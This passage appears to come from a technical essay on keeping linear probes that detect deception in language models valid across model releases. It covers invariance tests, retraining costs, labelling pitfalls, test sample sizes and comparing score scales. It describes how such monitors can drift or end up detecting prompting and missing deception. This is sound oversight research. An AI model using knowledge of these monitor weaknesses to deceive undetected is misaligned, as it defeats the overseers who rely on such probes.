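If a detector uses a fixed threshold, checking that its scores still correlate with other variables is a poor substitute for testing invariance, because a uniform shift in the scores changes the false-alarm rate but no correlation. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on cross-cultural research, agrees that invariance shouldn't be a precondition for comparison but questions whether correlations with outside measures can replace it. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance as a causal concept with consequences for theory. On that view, a failed invariance test is a reason to find out what else affects the score, which for a probe might be a new chat template or longer answers.

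### The case for retraining every time

A more practical objection is that nobody needs to know whether an old probe still works if a new one is easy to train. Fitting a linear probe takes a few hundred labeled examples and very little computing. Alpman and Altun, who study probe transfer, write that retraining on the new model takes few resources and is usually preferable when the original labeled texts are still available. In their comparison, a probe trained on the new model needed only about 4 to 57 labels, depending on the task, to match a transferred one.

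In those tasks, such as spotting unsafe requests, the label depends only on the text, so it remains valid for any model. For tasks that depend on the model's own behavior, Alpman and Altun say the team still needs labels from the new model. Deception is such a task, so the team can't simply reuse the labels from old transcripts.

Labelling data for retraining raises the same difficulties as labelling the original data. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that probes postpone the work of understanding a model from use to validation. If a team has to prompt the new checkpoint to deceive, a probe may learn to detect the prompting instead of the deception. Retraining after every release repeats this risk.

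A retrained probe also needs enough test data. Fifty labels may be enough to fit the probe, but the team would need about 85 further deceptive episodes to show that it catches more than 80% of such episodes. If the team has only 100 deceptive episodes in total, using most of them to test the frozen probe may be better than splitting them between training and testing a new one.

A new probe's scores are also on a different scale from the old probe's. If the alarm rate falls after a release that changed both the model and the probe, the model may be more honest or the new probe may be less sensitive. Sturgeon and colleagues' crossed design resolved this same ambiguity.

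A team that has plenty of trustworthy labels for each release and only wants a working detector can usually retrain it, measure its false positive and false negative rates on fresh episodes, and skip the tests of loadings and intercepts. The tests are more useful when labels are scarce, or when the team wants to claim that one checkpoint deceives less than another.

A team can also retrain and keep the old scale by running the frozen probe alongside the new one. Alpman and Altun report that an additional probe takes 16 kilobytes of memory and a few thousandths of a millisecond per prompt. Scoring the same episodes with both probes for at least one release shows how the two scales relate. The frozen probe will eventually drift too far to be useful, so the team should repeat this comparison each time it introduces a new probe, while the previous one still passes its tests.
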